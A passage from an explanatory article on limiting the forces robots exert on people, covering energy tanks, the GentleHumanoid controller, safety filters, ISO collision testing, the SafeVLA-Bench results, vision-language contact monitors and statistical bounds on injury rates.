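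A designer can avoid this bookkeeping by starting the tank with a very large amount of energy, but the tank then offers almost no protection. With 50 J, the 8 kg arm could reach 3.5 m/s, and the collision model predicts a force of about 2,700 N on a trapped hand at that speed.

### Why a passive controller can still hurt someone

Such a controller is still passive. Roughly, a passive system cannot give out more energy than it started with plus whatever has been put into it. Engineers value this property because a passive robot remains stable when it touches any passive object, even one that nobody has modelled. Zanella and colleagues call it a common misconception that passive robots are therefore safe.

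For example, suppose the controller of a yielding arm acts like a spring with a stiffness of 200 N/m that pulls the arm back to its resting place. The woman pushes the arm 20 cm aside to reach the sugar, which takes 40 N by the end of the push and stores 4 J in the spring. When she lets go, if nothing slows the 8 kg arm, it swings back through its resting place at 1 m/s. The controller is passive because all of the energy came from her. Adding just enough damping to stop the arm from overshooting reduces its top speed to 0.37 m/s, still twice the limit for a trapped hand.

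A robot can also do harm without moving. If a stiffer spring of 2,000 N/m pulls the gripper towards a point 10 cm below the surface of the woman's trapped hand, the gripper presses on the hand with 200 N for as long as it stays there. The system is stable, the arm has no kinetic energy, and an energy tank like the one above doesn't drain because v is zero. One design that Zanella and colleagues describe reduces the tank's starting balance by the energy stored in the controller's springs, which helps, but a separate limit on force is simpler to check.

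A limit on energy alone also doesn't restrict how quickly the robot delivers it. Raising the woman's forearm by 2 cm with a force of 25 N takes 0.5 J. If the robot takes one second, the lift is gentle and the power is 0.5 W. Doing it in 20 ms jerks her arm up at 1 m/s, with a power of 25 W, and might pull her off balance. Power is force times speed, so a limit of 1 W would keep the lift to at most 4 cm/s at that force. Some research also links the severity of head injuries to the rate at which energy enters the head.

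Researchers have limited power by adding damping or by putting a "valve" on the energy tank that restricts how fast the controller can draw energy from it. Zanella and colleagues note that a recent design that combines a tank with control barrier functions cannot strictly enforce upper limits on both energy and power at the same time. When a robot steadies someone, its arm barely moves, so the force and power limits probably matter most. The energy limit matters more when the robot passes a cup across the table.

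### A humanoid trained to yield

These methods correct or restrict an existing controller. *GentleHumanoid* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the controller itself to be gentle. The controller runs on a Unitree G1 humanoid and makes the robot follow a given movement, such as a hug, while its arms give way when something pushes on them.

In training, a simple reference model showed the robot how it should yield. The model treats the shoulders, elbows and hands as six small masses. A spring and damper pull each one towards its place in the planned movement with a force f, and the model scales that force down when it exceeds a cap τ:

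f_capped = min(1, τ/|f|) × f

Without the cap, the pull would grow as someone pushed the arm further from its path. The cap changed every five seconds between 5 and 15 N, and the controller received its current value, so a user can adjust the cap later.

The researchers also added virtual springs to give the simulated robot forces to yield to, because contact forces in physics simulators are noisy and occur only when the robot happens to hit something. Some springs resisted the arm where it had made contact, and others pulled the whole arm towards a posture from recordings of real people. The robot earned reward for moving like the reference model and lost reward when the contact force exceeded the cap by more than 10 N.

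Lu and colleagues compared the resulting controller with two other learned controllers, one trained without outside forces and one trained to withstand pushes of up to 30 N on the robot's hands.

| Test | GentleHumanoid | Trained without outside forces | Trained to withstand pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling a hand out of a hug (simulation) | About 10 N | Over 20 N | Over 13 N |
| Pulling an elbow or shoulder (simulation) | 7–10 N | 15–20 N | 15–20 N |
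| Moving the real robot's wrist | Close to the chosen cap | 24.6 N | 51.1 N |

The real robot was hardest to move when it ran the controller trained to withstand pushes. Training a humanoid to keep its balance when someone bumps it may therefore make it more dangerous for a person to be caught in its arms, unless the training also rewards yielding.

The robot also hugged a mannequin fitted with pressure sensors. When the researchers deliberately misplaced the mannequin, GentleHumanoid kept the forces steady, while the other two pressed harder or failed to complete the hug. With a cap of 5 N, GentleHumanoid also held a balloon, which the other two squeezed until they lost their balance.

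Forces usually stay within the cap, but this is not guaranteed. On the real robot, they occasionally exceeded it by 1 to 3 N, which Lu and colleagues attribute to differences between the simulation and reality. To respect the 10 N limit for passing a cup, a designer should therefore set the cap to 7 N or less. The cap also applies to each of the six points separately, so in a hug with a 10 N cap, the forces could in principle add up to 60 N.

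The range of caps is better suited to hugging than to supporting someone who stumbles. Older volunteers typically leaned on a robot's forearm with about 14 N, just under the highest cap. If the woman stumbles and puts 80 N on the arm, a controller that has learned to give way at 15 N will let her fall. Lu and colleagues demonstrate help with standing up, but a robot that does this would need to distinguish pushing from bearing a load, as the rule in the previous section does.

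### Training the robot or filtering its commands

A trained controller can be gentle throughout a movement, whereas a filter acts only when the robot is about to break a limit. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that if the robot's planner keeps proposing unsafe movements, the filter may interrupt abruptly, slow the task or find no safe command. They recommend designing safety into the robot's normal behaviour and adding explicit limits. A filter also allows anything within the limit, so a robot limited to 50 N could press with 49 N every time it passed a cup.

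Training provides evidence only about situations similar to the tests, and under DGUV's rule testers may not count learned behavior as protection.

Each method suits one of the two sets of limits in the kitchen robot's rules. Training is suitable for the limits on deliberate touch (10 N for the hand and 25 N for the forearm), where an overshoot of a few newtons is unpleasant at worst. The accident limits need a filter, because exceeding them can injure someone. The filter should run on a separate computer and not depend on the learned model.

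A vision-language-action model could choose the movement and the cap, while a controller like GentleHumanoid carries out the movement and the filter checks the commands. Lu and colleagues mention adding vision-language models in future work. The filter has to be close to the motors, because a learned controller often outputs positions instead of forces. GentleHumanoid, for example, sends target joint positions 50 times a second, and faster controllers in the joints turn the gap between target and actual position into force. With a stiffness of 2,000 N/m at the gripper, a target 12.5 mm inside the woman's arm produces 25 N. A filter that checks only whether the target is near her would miss this force.

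### What each guarantee depends on

| Method | What it provides | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Motion Unit | Speeds below those that caused a chosen injury in tests | Correct mass, shape and direction of contact, and a person who stands still |
| Expectable Motion Unit | Fewer startled people, with no guarantee | A similar task, and people who expect the robot to move |
| Control barrier function | The robot never crosses a stated limit | It starts within the limit, the model is accurate and the brakes are strong enough |
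| Energy tank | The controller adds no more than a set amount of energy | A small starting balance and a correct account of losses, pushes and refills |
| SARA shield | Energy below the injury limits wherever contact is possible | Known limits on sensor error, people no faster than 1.6 m/s who don't move hard into the robot, and a map of everything that could clamp them |
| GentleHumanoid | Forces near an adjustable cap, with no guarantee | Contacts similar to those in training |

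A laboratory can meet most of these conditions. Thumm and colleagues tracked people with a motion-capture system, although they say laser scanners or depth cameras would also work. A table bolted to the floor is easy to map. But in the kitchen, the map becomes wrong when someone moves a chair, and the limit on sensor error no longer holds when the teapot hides the woman's hand.

SARA shield also treats a complete stop as safe, although a stopped arm can keep a hand trapped. Thumm and colleagues leave freeing the hand to a separate reaction. They plan to extend the method to mobile robots and humanoids, which cannot always stop safely.

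The robot should therefore check the conditions as well as the limits, and have a slower setting for when a condition fails. For example, if the camera loses sight of the woman's hand, the software can assume the hand is trapped in the gripper's path.

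## Testing whether a robot keeps to its limits

Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) report in *Design, Validation, and Metrological Limits of Biofidelic Instrumentation in PFL Collaborative Robotics* that ISO's 2025 standard requires physical measurements to prove that a robot meets the contact limits, and accepts simulation only for finding places where a collision could happen. The tester therefore makes the robot hit an instrument that gives way like a part of the body.

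### Measuring a collision

The methods are in ISO's *Robotics — Collaborative applications* (2023), a specification numbered ISO/PAS 5672. Zimmermann, Huelke and Clermont (2022), in *Experimental Comparison of Biofidel Measuring Devices*, describe the usual instrument, which has a rubber or foam pad on top of a spring, and a force sensor. For the breakfast robot, one test could go like this:

1. The tester picks a contact from the risk assessment, such as the gripper coming down on the woman's hand on the worktop, and looks up the limits for that body region.
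2. The tester fits a matching spring and pad. For the hand, the spring has a stiffness of 75 N/mm, and a thin, hard pad imitates skin over bone.
3. The tester fixes the instrument to the worktop where the hand would be and lays pressure film on top.
4. The robot makes its movement with its real gripper and load. *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots*, which describes a similar test for robots that exercise patients' limbs, calls for the speed of normal use or of the worst case.
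5. The sensor takes at least 1,000 readings per second. The tester notes the highest peak and the force that remains after half a second.
6. The tester reads the highest pressure from the film. IFA's *Development of a force/pressure gauge*, from the German accident insurers' research institute, describes a film that turns red under pressure, so that a scanner can convert the depth of colour into a pressure map. An electronic film takes up to 700 readings per second instead.
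7. The tester compares every result with its limit. A peak of 230 N followed by a steady 155 N fails, because the sustained limit for the hand is 140 N.

If the hand is free to move, ISO offers two methods. The tester can mount the instrument so that it moves too, or fix it in place and convert the result. The collision model used earlier for speed limits gives a conversion:

F_free = F_fixed × √(m_H / (m_R + m_H))

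If the robot arm has an effective mass of 8 kg and the hand 0.6 kg, a reading of 500 N on the fixed instrument corresponds to 132 N on a free hand. The result depends heavily on the assumed masses. If the woman is leaning on her hand and its effective mass is 2 kg, the same reading corresponds to 224 N.

ISO's methods do not cover rubbing or shearing, so they can't be used to test a robot that washes someone. They also don't cover falls or include a way to find the contacts that need testing, so a robot can pass every test and still hurt someone in a way that nobody tested for.

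### How much the results vary

Zimmermann and colleagues compared three commercial instruments by hitting them with a pendulum with 0.5 or 1 J of energy. With the same settings, the peak forces they measured differed by about 5% on average and by up to 10%. IFA's *Correct evaluation of collaborative robot safety* (2021) gives a similar range. To allow for a 10% error, a tester could require a reading below 127 N when the limit is 140 N.

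Fast impacts are harder to measure. One of the three instruments had a moving part of about 1.5 kg, which swung too far and raised the reading by 10 to 25%. That error only makes a robot look more dangerous than it is. Underestimates are more worrying, and Hartmann and colleagues report that standard instruments underestimate the peak when an impact lasts less than about 10 ms. In the collision model, the 8 kg arm touches a free hand for about 9 ms, which is within that range. Pressure film is also too stiff to follow a curved or sharp tool and can bulge, which creates false peaks.

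The robot's posture affects the measured force far more than the choice of instrument does. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* reports 934 downward impacts by two collaborative arms. When the UR10e repeated an impact at the same place and speed, the standard deviation of the force never exceeded 4 N. But at 0.3 m/s, the formula fitted to its results predicts 454 N when the contact is 61 cm out from the base and 14 cm above it, and 210 N at 89 cm out and 46 cm up. A tester who measured only at the second position would underestimate the worst force by more than half.

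The arms also behaved differently after the impact. The UR10e bounced back, while the KUKA stayed in contact and oscillated. The researchers suggest that the UR10e could therefore use the 280 N limit for a short impact, while the KUKA would need to meet the 140 N limit. They do not expect their results to hold for other robots, or even for other contact points and directions on the same arms.

Some impacts can exceed a force limit even when the average is below it. In *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), 60 impacts at 0.4 m/s averaged 98 N, with a spread of 44 N. The researchers estimate that without the extra foam on their instrument, the average would have been 117 N and the spread 53 N. They call their method safe because it had predicted 175 or 210 N, well above the average. But if the spread is a standard deviation and the forces follow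 a bell curve, about a third of the impacts without foam would exceed the 140 N limit.

Some of that scatter was measurement error from impacts that missed the centre of the instrument. Some came from variation in when the robot received its stop command, which would also affect impacts on a person's hand. The tester should compare the limit with the worst impact, not the average.

### When the robot chooses its own movements

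Physical testing works well for a robot that repeats a fixed program. Its path is known, so there are few possible contacts to test. The results stay valid until someone changes the program, the tool or the surroundings. The Danish Technological Institute's *Pressure and force measurement of machines, robots, and mobile robots* describes testing the robot, tool and workpiece together for this reason.

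A learned model has no such list. In the bathing experiment, the vision-language-action model touched the wrong body parts, and a tester would probably not have chosen those parts in advance.

The number of tests also grows quickly. The collision map needed 27 combinations of position and speed for one contact point on the robot, moving in one direction. With ten contact points, six directions and five tools, the total would be 8,100 before any repeats, and any other tool would still be untested.

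Testing the safety filter is more practical than testing the model. Suppose the filter caps the gripper's speed near a worktop at 0.18 m/s and allows only registered tools. The tester can measure contact with the worst tool at that speed in the worst posture. If the robot passes, slower and gentler contacts should pass as well, whatever the model commands. This works only if the tester has found the worst posture. To help find it, the developer can run the model thousands of times in simulation, record where the robot touches something, and physically measure the most severe cases.

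### Completing a task and completing it safely

Developers usually judge vision-language-action models by how often they complete tasks. SafeVLA-Bench, by Fan and colleagues, adds safety scores to two existing sets of simulated tasks: LIBERO, in which an arm works at a table, and RoboCasa-365, which is set in kitchens. It has eight kinds of rule.

| What the rule limits | Default limit |
|---|---|
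| Force of the arm or gripper on furniture | 200 N |
| Force of a held object on furniture | 200 N |
| Highest force in any recorded contact | 200 N |
| Movement of objects that are not part of the task | 5 mm |
| Tilt of a carried object | 15° |
| Downward slip of a held object | 2 cm |
| Torque at any joint | 87 N·m |
| Contact between parts of the arm | None allowed |

Fan and colleagues tested 24 models, 18 at the table and nine in the kitchen, with three tested in both settings. The accompanying table gives some of the results.

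| Model | Setting | Task completed | No rule broken | Completed, but broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | Table | 97.6% | 82.0% | 17.0% |
| π0.5 | Table | 96.6% | 77.6% | 21.4% |
| π0.5 | Kitchen | 42.3% | 51.2% | 19.8% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Kitchen | 81.9% | 50.1% | 37.7% |

Fifteen models completed more than 90% of the table tasks, but each broke a rule in 18 to 28% of its runs. In the kitchen, each model broke a rule in 38 to 56% of its completed runs. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 completed nearly twice as many kitchen tasks as π0.5 but was no safer.

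The tasks are part of the problem. Every completed run of moving an object from a drawer to the counter broke a rule, whichever model controlled the robot. Either the task requires the robot to push hard or the rule is too strict for the task.

Training can reduce the violations. Fan and colleagues trained π0.5 on 607 pairs of completed runs, one safe and one unsafe, to prefer the safe run. On one group of table tasks, the share of runs without a violation rose from 85.0% to 90.8% on average, while the completion rate fell only from 99.5% to 98.7%.

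#### What the 200 N limit means

Fan and colleagues describe 200 N as a stand-in for the contact limits in ISO's 2016 specification. Those limits protect people and vary with the body region and the duration of contact. SafeVLA-Bench's scenes contain no people, and it applies the single 200 N limit to contact with cupboards, worktops and other objects.

The score could overstate or understate the danger to people, because the force on furniture is a poor guide to the force on a person. In the collision model, force rises with the square root of stiffness. If a worktop is 100 times as stiff as a hand, a movement that hits the worktop with 200 N would hit a trapped hand with only 20 N. But a robot that leans on a drawer with a steady 150 N satisfies the rule, though the same press would exceed the limit for a hand.

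The choice of limit also changes the results a great deal.

| Force limit | Table runs with no rule broken | Kitchen runs with no rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| 100 N | 60.9% | 26.3% |
| 200 N | 78.1% | 49.1% |
| 500 N | 87.0% | 76.8% |

Many of the excessive forces were very brief. At the table, the typical one lasted a single 50 ms control step. When Fan and colleagues counted only forces that lasted at least two steps, 64% of the force violations at the table and 30% of those in the kitchen disappeared. They warn that the simulator smooths out brief peaks and that its force values are partly artefacts.

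These weaknesses affect the percentages more than the main finding. Even with the two-step rule, the 15 best models at the table broke a rule in 10 to 22% of runs. In a small trial on a real arm, four of the 26 completed runs were also unsafe, although the trial checked only two kinds of rule and relied on people labelling videos. A high completion rate is not evidence of safety, but SafeVLA-Bench can't show how often these models would hurt someone.

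### Recognising contact from camera images

In *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*, Wang, Xu and Huang (2026) tested whether a vision-language model could watch a robot and catch such mistakes. They used TouchSafeBench, a set of 2,940 simulated episodes in which a robot and a person share a home.

Each question used images from three moments. In one task, the model had to decide whether the robot was touching nothing, an object or a person. In the other, it had to warn of contact that was about to happen. Each task had 450 clips, divided equally among the three answers.

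Wang and colleagues scored the answers with a measure called F1, which is high only if a model catches most real cases and raises few false ones:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of real cases it detected. The table gives the average F1 over the three answers when the model received ordinary colour images from four cameras. The last column covers clips in which the robot came close to a person but did not touch anything.

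| Observer | Contact now | Contact about to happen | False alarms on near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.2 | 47.5 | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.2 | 48.9 | 70.0% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 46.3 | 40.8 | 34.0% |
| Human expert | 74.1 | 75.3 | 22.2% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best warning score in any set-up, 51.2, using coloured depth images from the robot's arm and the person's head. On average across all set-ups, the models recognised 39% of contacts with a person and 21% of contacts with an object. They often detected a wall filling the gripper camera's view but still classified the robot as not touching it.

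The human scores are rough because only one expert took part, answering each clip once and seeing just 300 of the 900 clips from all four cameras. But the scores suggest that the images contained evidence the models missed. Results on real recordings were similar. GPT-5.5 was right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing, when it judged whether a robot was within a metre of someone. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which may do better.

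A monitor is more useful for warning of contact than for recognising it, because force sensors in the arm can detect contact faster. But there is little time for a warning. The clips of people about to be hit ended 0.17 to 0.67 s before contact, and an arm moving at 1 m/s needs 0.3 s just to brake. A monitor with these scores could be an extra source of caution, but it would raise an alarm on seven near misses out of ten, which would keep interrupting a robot that has to work close to people.

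### How many trials show that harm is rare

A developer may want to claim that the robot almost never hurts anyone, and may have run many trials without an injury. If each touch has a probability p of causing harm, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent touches is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

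p ≈ 3/n

The table applies this to a robot that steadies the woman twice a day.

| Touches without harm | Harm rate could still be | For her, that could mean |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | Seven injuries a year |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | One injury every 16 months |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | One injury every 137 years |

Three thousand trials might be enough for slight bruises, but not for broken bones.

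The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. If a developer tests 100 touches in each of 30 homes and the failures depend on the layout of the home, the evidence is closer to 30 trials than to 3,000, and the bound on the failure rate is 10%. Trials with healthy volunteers provide little evidence about frail users, and the developer has to restart the count for each new version of the model.

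A test with no violations can still be weak evidence that a robot is safe. In SafeVLA-Bench, none of the 22,500 runs exceeded the torque limit, so the formula gives a rate below 1 in 7,500. But the torque never came near the limit, and the runs covered only 58 simulated tasks. Although the result holds for those simulations, a buyer can conclude almost nothing from it about a real kitchen.

Trials alone are an impractical way to verify limits on severe harm. A safety function would have to run for about 6.8 million hours without a failure, or 770 years on one robot, to show that it meets the industrial limit of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. Engineers instead calculate the failure rate from the known reliability of the parts and from how the system responds when one fails. Nobody has an equivalent calculation for a learned model, which is another reason to use a conventional filter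 to enforce the limits that prevent serious injury.

Trials are more informative when the developer records the force of every touch, not only whether it caused harm. If the limit for steadying an arm is 25 N, 3,000 touches that never exceeded 15 N are much better evidence that the robot will stay within the limit than 3,000 that often reached 24 N. However, developers cannot use force records from normal touches to predict failures of a different kind, such as the robot mistaking a knife for a spoon.

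### Injury records

Records from robots in daily use would be the most direct evidence. There appears to be no public count of injuries from collaborative robots or humanoids that also includes how many hours the robots worked or how often they touched people. Without those figures, a low injury count could mean that the robots are safe or only that few people were near them. Agility's earlier humanoids, for example, worked behind barriers, so even a record with no injuries would be little evidence of how safe a robot is when it shares a room with people.

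Unreported injuries are a further problem. If people report only a fraction r of injuries, then n touches without a report bound the rate at about

p ≈ 3/(nr)

Suppose 1,000 care robots each steady someone twice a day for a year, for a total of 730,000 touches, and the manufacturer receives no reports of injury. If people report every injury, the expected number of injuries in such a year is probably no more than three. If they report one in ten, it could be 30. Bruises are likely to go unreported, especially among people with dementia, who may not remember how they got them. Injury reports also rarely include a measured force, and without one, investigators cannot tell whether the robot exceeded its limit or the limit was too high.

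A care provider could collect better data from the start. The robot can log the force and body region of every contact, along with the software version it was running, and carers can check the person's skin at regular intervals, whether or not anyone has complained. Comparing the logs with the skin checks would show which contacts left a mark. It would also provide the measurements on frail people that the volunteer studies lack. But the provider would have to keep a detailed record of where and how the robot touches the person, and she would have to agree to that too.
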